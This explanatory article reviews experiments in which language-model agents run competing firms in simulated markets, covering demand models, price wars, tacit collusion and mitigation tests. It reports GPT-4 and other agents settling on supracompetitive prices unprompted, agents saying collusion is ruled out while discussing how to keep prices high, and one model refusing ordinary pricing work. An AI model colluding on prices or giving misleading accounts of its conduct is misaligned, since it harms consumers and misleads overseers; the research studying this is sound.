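# Market competition between AI agents: price wars, brand loyalty and strategic adaptation in simulated markets

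## How a market of AI firms is built and judged

A simulated market of AI firms is a computer experiment in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) run competing businesses. Each model controls one firm. It sets a price or an output, or manages a whole shop, then learns what it sold and what its rivals did, and decides again. These markets range from two sellers of one unnamed product to towns of restaurants with simulated diners, or vending businesses that run for a simulated year. Researchers use them to find out what prices and strategies emerge when the sellers' decisions are not scripted, and how closely the results resemble competition between human firms. The findings have practical relevance because companies have begun to price with generative AI, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*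 (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

An *LLM agent* here is a large language model that acts repeatedly through tools or structured replies, with some memory of earlier rounds. A *firm agent* is an LLM agent that runs a selling firm, and a *customer agent* is one that decides where to buy.

### The loop

The experiment by Fish and colleagues uses a simple version of the loop that all the simulations share. Two firm agents compete for 300 rounds. At the start of each round, the program sends each agent a prompt containing a goal (maximise profit in the long run), the unit cost, some text to discourage absurdly high prices, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The prompt also includes the plans and insights that the agent wrote down in the previous round. An LLM retains nothing between calls, so the record and these notes are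 the agent's only memory. The agent explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The simulator then uses a demand formula to calculate each firm's sales from the two prices, and adds a line to the record for the next round.

The agents never see the formula. They cannot exchange messages, and nobody tells them that the rival is a computer too.

Other studies replace the formula with customer agents, or give firm agents tools for ordering stock or writing advertisements as well as a price to set. *Deployment* means how researchers set a model up to act: its prompt, the history it sees, the form of its output and how often it decides. Small deployment choices need more care than they would with ordinary software. For example, Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because they saw no reason to assume that an LLM would behave the same regardless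 of the size of the currency unit.

### Fixed rules, learning programs and language models

Economists were simulating markets with agent-based models long before LLMs. In these models, the programmer gives each software agent an explicit rule and lets the agents interact. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, give the example of a firm that lowers its price by 5% when its stock exceeds a target. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, that the rule can also be an equation, a random draw or something the agent learns from data. Anyone who reads the code for the 5% rule can see why the firm cut its price, and runs with the same starting conditions and random seed give the same result.

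Instead of coding a pricing rule for an LLM firm, the researcher states a goal in ordinary language, and the model generates the firm's response to events such as a full warehouse. Such an agent can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but the researcher can't read its pricing rule in the code. Repeated runs of the same market also differ, so one run is weak evidence. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling*, compare the LLM to an engine and the rest of the simulation to a chassis, which different specialists can improve separately. The two are harder to judge separately than this comparison suggests. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the market's rules, with the same agents and payoffs, moved outcomes about as much as large differences between model families.

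A closer relative of the LLM firm is the pricing program that learns by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied one called Q-learning, which works from a table. Each row stands for a pair of prices that the two firms might have charged last round, each column for a price the firm could charge now, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row and sometimes picks at random. Then it revises the one cell it used:

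$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old estimate} + \alpha\times(\text{profit this round} + \delta\times\text{best estimate in the next row})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and the discount factor $\delta$ is the weight on next-round profit. Learning is slow because only one cell changes at a time. At a mid-range setting, the programs' strategies took an average of 850,000 rounds to stop changing, which would take years even if each round lasted only a few minutes.

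An LLM is trained before the simulation begins, and its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay fixed throughout. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes this fixed model as the engine of adaptation inside the simulated world. In the pricing loop, the agent can learn about its market only through the text of the record and the notes. This lets it adapt within a few dozen rounds, but makes its strategy harder to examine. Calvano and colleagues could look up in the finished table what a program would do after any pair of prices, including pairs that never came up. An LLM has no such table, so researchers have to infer its strategy from its behaviour and the reasons it writes down.

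### Competing on price or on output

Most of the small experiments use one of two textbook models. In *Bertrand competition*, firms choose prices and customers respond. In *Cournot competition*, firms choose output, and total output sets the price.

Two benchmarks apply to both. The *competitive price* is the price at the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, where no firm gains by changing only its own decision. The *monopoly price* maximises the firms' joint profit. A price that stays above the competitive price is *supracompetitive*.

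In the simplest Bertrand market, the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. A rival can gain by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so two firms with equal costs end up charging cost. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and can keep some profit. Suppose the market price is 13 minus total output, and a unit costs 1 to make. If each firm makes 4 units, the price is 5, each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If both cut output to 3 units, the price rises to 7 and each earns 18. But one firm could then earn 20.25 by expanding to 4.5 units, which would lower the price to 5.5 and the other firm's profit to 13.5.

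The competitive price can therefore be higher than cost. In this example it is 5, while a unit costs 1, so prices above cost do not by themselves show that firms are competing less than they could.

### A worked duopoly

Pricing experiments often replace the winner-takes-all rule with a smoother one called logit demand. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes the two-firm version as the standard benchmark in research on algorithmic collusion, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses it to compare Q-learning and LLM agents on the same footing. The number of units that firm $i$ sells is

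$$q_i = M\,\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{a_0/\mu}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of customers and $n$ is the number of firms. Firm $i$ sells a product of quality $a_i$ at price $p_i$, so $a_i-p_i$ is roughly what a customer gains by buying it. $a_0$ is the value of buying nothing (the outside option), and raising it reduces the total number of buyers. The sum in the denominator runs over all the firms. $\mu$ determines how sensitive customers are to price. When $\mu$ is small, the products are close substitutes and a slight price difference moves many customers. Customers stay with the product they prefer when $\mu$ is large. If each unit costs $c_i$, the firm's profit is $(p_i-c_i)\,q_i$.

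Calvano and colleagues used two firms, each with quality 2 and unit cost 1, and set $\mu$ = 0.25 and the outside option to 0. Fish and colleagues reused these values. With 100 customers, the market looks like this.

| Prices (firm A / firm B) | Units sold (A / B) | Customers who buy nothing | Profit (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: 1.473 / 1.473 | 47.1 / 47.1 | 5.7 | 22.3 / 22.3 |
| Monopoly: 1.925 / 1.925 | 36.5 / 36.5 | 27.0 | 33.7 / 33.7 |
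| A undercuts: 1.66 / 1.925 | 62.4 / 21.6 | 16.0 | 41.2 / 20.0 |

At the price in the first row, what a firm would gain per unit from a slightly higher price is balanced by what it would lose from customers leaving. For logit demand, this happens when the margin over cost equals $\mu/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the firm's share of all customers. With $s$ = 0.471, the margin is 0.25/0.529, or 0.473, which gives the price of 1.473. For a single owner of both firms, a customer who leaves A for B is no loss, so only customers who stop buying altogether count. The best margin is then $\mu$ divided by the share who buy nothing, which is 0.25/0.270, or 0.925.

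In the third row, B charges the monopoly price and A's best reply is about 1.66. This cut of 0.265 makes a customer nearly three times as likely to choose A as B. A's profit rises by more than a fifth, while B's falls below what it would earn at the competitive price, so B has a reason to cut too. If the firms take turns, each choosing the best price against the other's latest one, prices go from 1.925 to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51, 1.49 and on down towards 1.47. This is a *price war*, a run of price cuts in which rivals respond to each other's cuts. Each cut raises the profit of the firm that makes it, given its rival's current price, but both firms end up earning a third less than at the start.

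### Why high prices can last

The arithmetic changes once the firms expect to meet again. Suppose both charge 1.925, and each will answer any cut by going to the competitive price and staying there for good, a plan that economists call a grim trigger. To two decimals, a firm that undercuts gains 41.17 − 33.75 = 7.42, once. In each later round it loses 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46. If a unit of profit next round is worth $\delta$ today, all those later losses add up to $11.46\,\delta/(1-\delta)$, and undercutting does not pay when

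$$11.46\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;7.42,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{7.42}{18.88}\approx 0.39.$$

Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, about 40%. This is easy to meet, since a shop that changes its prices daily would fall below it only if it valued tomorrow's profit at less than about 40% of today's. If $\delta$ is at least 0.65, a single round of retaliation at the competitive price, followed by a return to 1.925, is enough to deter the cut.

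*Tacit coordination* means that firms sustain high prices without any agreement or communication, because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. A *cartel* is an explicit agreement between sellers on prices, output or customers. The difference matters in law because most jurisdictions permit tacit coordination, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. They also cite the folk theorem, a result in game theory which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. In the duopoly above, these outcomes include the monopoly price, the competitive price and many prices in between. Theory alone does not determine which price two particular sellers will reach, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

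With Q-learning programs Calvano and colleagues got high prices. They reported results as a profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi_N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Zero means full competition and one means a perfect joint monopoly. Across their settings the gain ranged from 70% to 90%, or about 30 to 33 per firm in the units of the table.

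They did not take that as proof of collusion, and their next test is more useful for judging LLM experiments. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. Starting from a shared price of 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54, largely regardless of the size of the cut. In most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The program that cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They also ran programs that could not see past prices, and the gain nearly vanished. When they lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, just under the threshold, the gain fell to 16%, although it had started falling well above the threshold.

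High prices can also come from a failure to optimise. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs in a Cournot market restrict output, and called this collusion. But the effect was even larger when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, so that threats of punishment could not work. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had not learned to play well. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also warns against equating supracompetitive pricing with collusion. A high average price in an LLM experiment is therefore not enough to show collusion, and one also needs to know what happens after a firm cuts its price.

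Researchers dispute how far the Q-learning result applies to actual shops. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms use the method much, and they cite later work in which enough random exploration removed the effect, or in which trained programs stopped colluding once they moved to a different market. Calvano and colleagues had already found a similar problem. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before it recovered, because each pair had learned to coordinate in its own way. LLMs might avoid this problem because they bring the same background knowledge to every pairing, but only experiments with LLMs can settle that.

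### Customers with a memory

In the duopoly above, only the sellers remember anything. Logit customers respond to today's prices and qualities, so a seller who wins them with a discount has no advantage the next day. *Brand loyalty* is a customer's added tendency, at equal price and quality, to buy again from the same seller because of past purchases. By this definition, a diner who returns to a restaurant because its food is better or still the cheapest is not loyal, and counting repeat visits does not distinguish such diners from loyal ones.

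Researchers can add loyalty to the formula by adding a bonus to $a_i$ for the firm the customer last bought from. In the worked market, a bonus of 0.10 affects the customer's choice as much as a price cut of 0.10 by that firm, and at equal prices it raises the odds of a repeat purchase by about half. That would make firms less tempted to undercut an established rival, but it would also make early discounts more valuable, because customers are easier to keep once won. Customer agents have no such term to set, so researchers have to test for loyalty by holding price and quality equal and checking whether the agents still favor the firm they last bought from.

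### Three levels of match

The same simulation can be realistic by one standard and unrealistic by another, depending on what the LLM represents. Some researchers use the LLM as a stand-in for a human manager or shopper, and compare the results with human markets. Fish and colleagues treat it as a new kind of economic agent, so the relevant comparison is with markets where companies actually delegate their pricing to LLMs.

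Under either reading, a simulation can match reality at three levels, from weakest to most demanding. It shows the *same pattern* if its effects go in the right direction, such as prices rising when there are fewer sellers or falling after a newcomer arrives. It shows the *same magnitude* if the size of the effect is also right. It makes a *correct prediction* if it correctly gives a figure for a market before anyone has measured it. The first two levels follow Axtell and Farmer, who separate models that reproduce aggregate patterns from models that reproduce the numbers, first in aggregate and then for individuals. They treat forecasting as a separate and unsolved problem.

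A model can match the direction of an effect seen in human markets better than its size, as the Q-learning programs seem to. Their profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Human subjects in laboratory markets also find it harder to keep prices up as sellers are added. But the early human experiments rarely found tacit collusion with three sellers and almost never with four, so the programs' decline looks too slow, although some more recent experiments have found human groups of three or four that do about as well as the programs.

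Matching a pattern is fairly easy because many different mechanisms can produce the same one. According to Epstein (1999), a good fit shows that the model's rules are sufficient to generate the outcome. It doesn't show whether real firms follow those rules, and an LLM's rules are hidden anyway. Even so, many studies test only whether patterns match, or don't test even that. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 papers that simulate social behaviour with LLMs and found that 7 had no human baseline. Some studies do test magnitude. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists one that compared simulated shoppers with human survey data on average willingness to pay and on price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price.

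Prediction is hard, according to Axtell and Farmer, because a forecast has to start from the market as it is today. Every simulated firm and household needs a plausible current state, and the data for that seldom exist. LLM agents add another difficulty, because the model may have been trained on accounts of the price war it is supposed to reproduce, so a fair test needs a market whose outcome came after the model's training.

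## Pricing experiments between identical agents

The simplest market of LLM firms has two sellers, both run by the same model, that can communicate only through their prices. This setting favours tacit coordination because both sellers start with the same knowledge and similar tendencies.

### The first experiments

Han, Wu and Xiao ran one of the earliest of these markets in 2023, and other researchers still use their design. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, took it up again in 2026. Each of the two firms pays 2 dollars per unit. A firm that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells

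$$q = 1400 - 200p + 100r$$

units, which makes the competitive price 6 dollars and the monopoly price 8. An agent sees both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 20 rounds. Every 20 rounds it also reviews summary statistics and revises its strategy. Coordination pays less here than in the logit duopoly. Each firm earns 3,200 dollars a round at the competitive price and 3,600 at the monopoly price, an eighth more, whereas the logit firms gain about half.

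Researchers call this method smart agent-based modelling. Wu and colleagues described it at length in the same year, with firm pricing as one of their three case studies. They recommend two precautions, both of which turned out to matter: testing the model on its own before building a simulation around it, and rewording the prompts to see whether the results hold. Rewording the prompts is roughly equivalent to changing a parameter in an ordinary simulation.

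These early studies also tested whether rivals would start to cooperate without being prompted to. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, counted cooperation as spontaneous only if the prompt contained no instruction to cooperate. They also left out phrases such as "price war" so that the prompts would not reveal what kind of experiment it was. In their pricing game, they compared the prices two firms set with and without conversation, and searched the transcripts for signs of agreement. They report that cooperation emerged gradually in this game and in two others.

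One of the other two, a number-guessing game, included a control in which the prompt explicitly told players to cooperate. Those players all chose the same number after a single round of discussion, while players without the instruction converged more slowly over the discussion. Wu and colleagues also wanted to exclude cooperation that comes from a model's training to be agreeable, but it is hard to see how behaviour in the game could distinguish this from a discovery that cooperation is advantageous. In the pricing game, firms that talk can also simply agree on a price, so a high price is not evidence of tacit coordination.

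### GPT-4 against a copy of itself

Fish and colleagues did not let the agents talk to each other. They ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, using the logit duopoly and the loop of records and notes described earlier.

The researchers first tested whether five models could find the profit-maximising price in a market without a rival, giving each model three runs of 300 rounds. GPT-4 settled on that price in all three runs, and after round 100 it captured 99% of the available profit in 96% of rounds. None of the other four ever found it. Claude Instant settled on the wrong prices, and Claude 2.1 ended two of its runs early by declining to give pricing advice that might take advantage of consumers. This test matters because a model that can't find the best price on its own might charge too much against a rival by mistake. When the researchers erased GPT-4's plans and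 insights after every round, it reached the best price in only 6 of another 12 solo runs, compared with 12 out of 12 when it kept them.

They then paired GPT-4 with itself, using two prompts that shared the same opening. It described the task and gave long-run profit as the top priority. The rest differed by a few lines:

- The *profit prompt* encouraged the agent to explore many pricing strategies, and repeated that it should not do anything to undermine profitability.
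- The *volume prompt* also encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive options for gathering data. It added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and that the agent should commit to a strategy only once it was confident of having found the most profitable one.

Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 rounds, and the researchers measured prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473. With the volume prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit per firm was 28.6, which is 55% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. The profit prompt produced significantly higher prices, and total profits close to the monopoly level. In some of its runs, the firms overshot the monopoly price of 1.925, and both would have earned more by charging less.

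The volume prompt, unlike the profit prompt, includes the fact that a lower price sells more. Fish and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the gap by asking new agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. All 20 answers for each prompt were yes. The agents with the profit prompt therefore already knew this, so the wording must have changed what they attended to. The experiment can't show which words had this effect, because the prompts also differ in their wording on risk and on when to commit.

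Prices stayed high when the researchers added random shocks to demand and, in another set of runs, when they gave one firm a better product. When one firm used each prompt, both still priced above the competitive level, but the firm with the volume prompt charged less and earned more.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so two bidders who value the item equally should bid its full value and earn nothing. GPT-4 bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

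### Looking for the threat behind the price

When fear of retaliation keeps both firms from cutting prices, the record shows only two steady high prices. Economists call what happens in a run the *path of play*, and what a firm would have done in other circumstances its *off-path* behaviour. A stable run contains no direct evidence of how a firm would respond to a deep cut.

In their off-path analysis, Fish and colleagues used the plans that each agent wrote for its next round to examine whether the agents expected a price war and whether that expectation changed their prices. Calvano and colleagues had instead forced a price cut.

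The researchers split all the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". Because some of these might have been plans to start a price war, they used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with reference sentences about avoiding and about starting one. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were closer to the sentences about avoiding a price war. About 60% of those came from runs with the profit prompt, the one that led to higher prices.

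This is only a correlation, so the researchers next manipulated the plans. They returned to rounds 2 to 13 of the finished runs and, for one agent at a time, replaced the plan with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased the insights file, and let the agent set its price again. They call this *implantation*. Repeating it with three different sentences across 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 rounds gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

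The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, a little under a tenth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 with the volume prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take the smaller increase as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them.

Erasing the notes probably did not raise prices by itself, because a second implantation done in the same way lowered them. The researchers sorted all the plan sentences into 20 groups by meaning and found that the group most typical of the volume prompt was about undercutting the competitor. When they implanted four sentences from this group, prices fell by 0.038. The fall was larger with the profit prompt (0.050) than with the volume prompt (0.025), the reverse of the pattern for price-war sentences.

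Actual replies to price changes are a separate matter, and for these Fish and colleagues estimated a regression on rounds 101 to 300:

$$p_{i,t} = k_i + \beta_{\text{own}}\,p_{i,t-1} + \beta_{\text{rival}}\,p_{j,t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is firm $i$'s price in round $t$, $p_{j,t-1}$ is its rival's price one round earlier, and $k_i$ is a constant for each firm in each run. A positive $\beta_{\text{rival}}$ means that a firm tends to follow its rival's price up and down, and a positive $\beta_{\text{own}}$ means that the adjustment fades gradually. The estimates of $\beta_{\text{rival}}$ and $\beta_{\text{own}}$ were 0.103 and 0.484 with the profit prompt, and 0.022 and 0.280 with the volume prompt. The profit-prompt pairs, which had higher prices, reacted more strongly and for longer, as one would expect if retaliation kept prices up.

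The reactions are small, though. When a rival lowers its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt lowers its own by about 0.01 in the next round. In the worked duopoly, a firm that cuts from 1.925 to 1.66 for a single round gains 7.4. If its rival responded as the regression suggests, the later losses from that response would total only about 2.6, so the cut would be profitable. The Q-learning programs punished cuts far more heavily. The regression averages over many small price movements, and GPT-4 might have responded much more harshly to a deep cut, but only an experiment that forced such a cut could show this. The evidence that the agents expect a price war is therefore stronger than the evidence that a cut would actually start one.

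### What a stated reason proves

An agent's explanation comes from the same model as its price, and it can sound plausible but have little to do with how the agent made the decision. For example, outside the experiment, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, and it replied that it would not. The plans were also an imperfect guide to action, since one of the 20 groups of sentences was about lowering production costs, which the agent could not change.

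Implantation gives stronger evidence than reading the plans, because it changes the text and measures the effect on price. Fish and colleagues compare their results with a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with weaker cognitive skills favoured undercutting in surveys and also set lower prices in practice. Skill might have affected those prices in some way other than through the managers' views on undercutting, and researchers cannot change a manager's thoughts and repeat the month to check.

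The method shows that written plans influence prices in the direction the plans imply. It doesn't fully show that fear of a price war caused the effect, because all three implanted sentences also contain advice, such as avoiding drastic price drops or constant undercutting. An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it didn't care about the reason. A cleaner test would implant the same advice with a different reason, or with none. The existing test also covers only one price decision early in the run, when prices were still being worked out, so it doesn't show what kept them high 200 rounds later.

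If the fear of future losses deters price cuts, agents that care less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewriting the volume prompt to say that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, practically the same as the 1.689 under the original prompt. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because any mention of the future draws attention to it. The price result counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because the prompt didn't specify how much less later profit was worth. An agent could follow the instruction and still value next-round profit above the 39% threshold at which permanent retaliation deters a cut.

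Fish and colleagues conclude that high prices are due in part to concerns about price wars, and "in part" is about right. The source of these concerns is unknown, but they suggest it may be documents about competition law in the training data, including studies like their own.

### Newer models

Because GPT-4 was old by the time the final version of the study appeared, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning effort. They ran only the profit prompt, again 21 times. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, which are 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Average profit was 27.2, or 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. GPT-5.2 was much more capable than GPT-4, but it still kept prices well above the competitive level. Its profits were well below the near-monopoly profits that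 GPT-4 had reached with the same prompt.

A broader comparison found less uniform results. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) turned the same duopoly into a standard test of how collusive a model's pricing is. The agents use software tools to look up past prices and keep notes, and most models play 21 runs against themselves. The score for a run is the average price over the last 50 rounds, rescaled so that 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Prices below this range count as 0 and prices above it as 1. Two other measures help to interpret the score. The first is the number of solo runs, out of three, in which the model finds the most profitable price. The second is reliability, calculated as 1 minus the standard deviation of the score between runs.

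| Model | Collusion score | Solo runs that found the best price | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 | 0.82 |

In each company's series, the newer model priced closer to the competitive level. GPT-5 priced almost exactly at that level, with little variation between runs. It also passed the solo test every time, so lack of skill does not explain its low prices. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to interpret because it failed that test in all three runs.

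Better models don't necessarily compete harder. GPT-5.2, released a few months after GPT-5 in the same series, had an average price of 1.79, which is about 0.70 on the same scale. *EconEvals* notes the discrepancy and points to two other differences. GPT-5 ran at its default reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2 ran at a high one, and the agents' architecture was different. No experiment has varied these one at a time, so for now a collusion score describes a model in a particular deployment and is weak evidence about the model alone.

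### The same market in two languages

Neves and Bussmann, of the Brazilian competition authority CADE, varied the prompt language in the market of Han, Wu and Xiao. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted in English or Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, prompted in Portuguese. Some agents got a neutral prompt, and others got an *active persona*, an extra line that encouraged them to explore prices in search of more profit. In a third condition, agents with the active persona could also talk before each decision. The table gives each firm's median price in dollars.

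| Model and language | Neutral, no talk | Active, no talk | Active, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 / 6.20 | 7.30 / 7.30 | 6.79 / 6.82 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 / 7.00 | 8.30 / 8.30 | 4.95 / 5.44 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 / 7.36 | 7.01 / 8.90 | 7.02 / 7.21 |

When the agents did not talk to each other, every median price was above the competitive price of 6, but higher prices did not always bring higher profits. The neutral English agents' prices swung widely, and they earned an average of about $3,180 a round, slightly less than the $3,200 they would have made if both had always charged 6. The neutral Portuguese agents kept steadier prices and earned about $3,500.

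Conversation did not raise prices. Gemini agents' median prices were lower when they could talk than when they couldn't, in both English and Portuguese, and the Portuguese medians fell below the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann's own figures contradict their claim that, when agents could talk, the Portuguese Gemini agents did better than the English ones in prices and profits.

The transcripts would still interest a competition lawyer. In round 17 of the English run, one agent suggested raising prices by 5 to 10 cents, and the other agreed that the range was reasonable for the next round. In later rounds the agents said explicit collusion was out of the question but continued to discuss how to keep prices up. An agent's statement that it is not colluding is therefore weak evidence, whatever prices it sets.

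Neves and Bussmann took the figures from runs they chose as representative, and they do not report how much repeated runs varied. A difference between English and Portuguese could therefore be due to language or chance. The study shows that prices above the competitive level also appear with other models and a different demand formula, but it can't establish how much language or conversation matters.

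### A replication with DeepSeek

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) is the closest and most recent replication of the original experiment. It used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, and left the prompts, notes and number of runs unchanged. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices and profits than the volume prompt, though prices were lower than with GPT-4. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the volume prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

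Price wars came up in 1,610 sentences of the plans, compared with 239 for GPT-4. The profit prompt accounted for 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding a price war, and the volume prompt for 69.7% of those about starting one or responding aggressively. Garra had no budget for implantation, so this is only a correlation.

The regression gave a different result for DeepSeek. Its agents changed their prices much less from round to round, and those with the volume prompt reacted more strongly to their rival (0.165) than those with the profit prompt (0.077). Stronger reactions went with lower prices, the reverse of the GPT-4 result, even when Garra looked only at earlier rounds, before prices had settled. This weakens the case that retaliation keeps prices high, since firms that just match each other's moves will produce a positive coefficient at any price level.

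Two findings of the original study have held up with newer models. Pairs of agents can still settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude, as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both did with the profit prompt. Changing a few lines of the prompt also still made a large difference with DeepSeek, although nobody has reported results for GPT-5.2 with the volume prompt. Near-monopoly profits have not reappeared, and high prices are not universal, given the results for GPT-5 and for DeepSeek with the volume prompt. The causal test of price-war fear has been run only on GPT-4. GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these experiments, dates from December 2025.

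### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra also tried three ways of lowering prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to penalties.

The second was a penalty that the agents were not told about and saw only as reduced profit. It was based on economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartel enforcement. In each round, the program multiplies a firm's sales by the amount its price exceeds the competitive price and adds 15% of the result to a running total of damages, which shrinks by 10% per round. It then multiplies this total by a probability of detection, which rises when prices stay high, and deducts the result from the firm's profit. If both firms hold the monopoly price, the total settles at about 25 and the probability at 0.66, so each firm loses about 16 of its 33.75 in profit and keeps less than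 the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price.

The third measure added a competitor, a simple program that drew a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round, close to the old competitive price. The extra seller lowered the competitive price for the two LLM firms to 1.389. Each condition had seven runs per prompt.

| Measure | Competitive price | Profit prompt: average price | Runs above competitive | Volume prompt: average price | Runs above competitive |
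|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.473 | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.473 | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.389 | 1.325 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, and the hidden penalty removed most of it. Garra searched the plans in the penalty runs for words such as "fine" and "penalty" and found no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator. They apparently just learned that high prices earned less. With the volume prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it.

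The difference between the prompts was no longer statistically significant after either of the first two measures, but with seven runs per prompt, this is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared. The ranking of the measures is also provisional, because the tests in the main results compare the two prompts within each condition, not each measure with the baseline.

The penalty would be difficult to copy in practice because the program calculates the exact competitive price from the demand formula, while a real authority would have to estimate it and defend the estimate in court. Adding the entrant requires no such estimate, and it had the largest effect. But it pushed prices below the level at which either firm was doing the best it could, and Garra warns that this may be excessive pressure rather than a return to normal competition. The entrant takes customers from the other two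 sellers, as any competitor would, but its random prices may also have disrupted the DeepSeek pairs' habit of following each other, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

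## Pricing experiments between unlike agents

Sellers in a real market buy their pricing software from different companies and set it up in different ways. A seller's agent that raises its price may then face a rival that doesn't follow, or one that takes its customers. Experiments that pair a model with itself can't show whether high prices last when the agents differ. Three studies from 2026 tested this by varying the sellers' deployment, algorithm or model.

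### A market where the cheapest seller takes everyone

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) chose the form of Bertrand competition in which high prices should be hardest to sustain. In each period, 1,000 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 0.36. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and most agents choose from 21 prices between 0.10 and 0.36, in steps of 0.013. The monopoly price is 0.36, which gives the two firms a joint profit of 260 per period.

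Because prices move in steps, the competitive price can be slightly above cost. If both firms charge $k$ steps above cost, each sells 500 units and earns $6.5k$. A firm that cuts its price by one step sells 1,000 units and earns $13(k-1)$, which is more only if $k$ is greater than 2. Prices of 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126 are therefore all competitive, and if both firms charge any more than that, either can earn more by undercutting the other.

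The first experiments in this market used no LLMs. Seven standard learning algorithms, which adjust their prices by a fixed formula, competed in all 28 possible pairings, and each pairing was run ten times for 10 million periods. In 25 pairings, the market price, meaning the lower of the two prices, ended in the competitive range. If a rival often charges 0.30, prices just below 0.30 earn the most, so the algorithm shifts towards them. The rival's sales then collapse, and the rival lowers its price in turn. Most of these algorithms rate a price by what it has earned and ignore how today's price might change the rival's price tomorrow.

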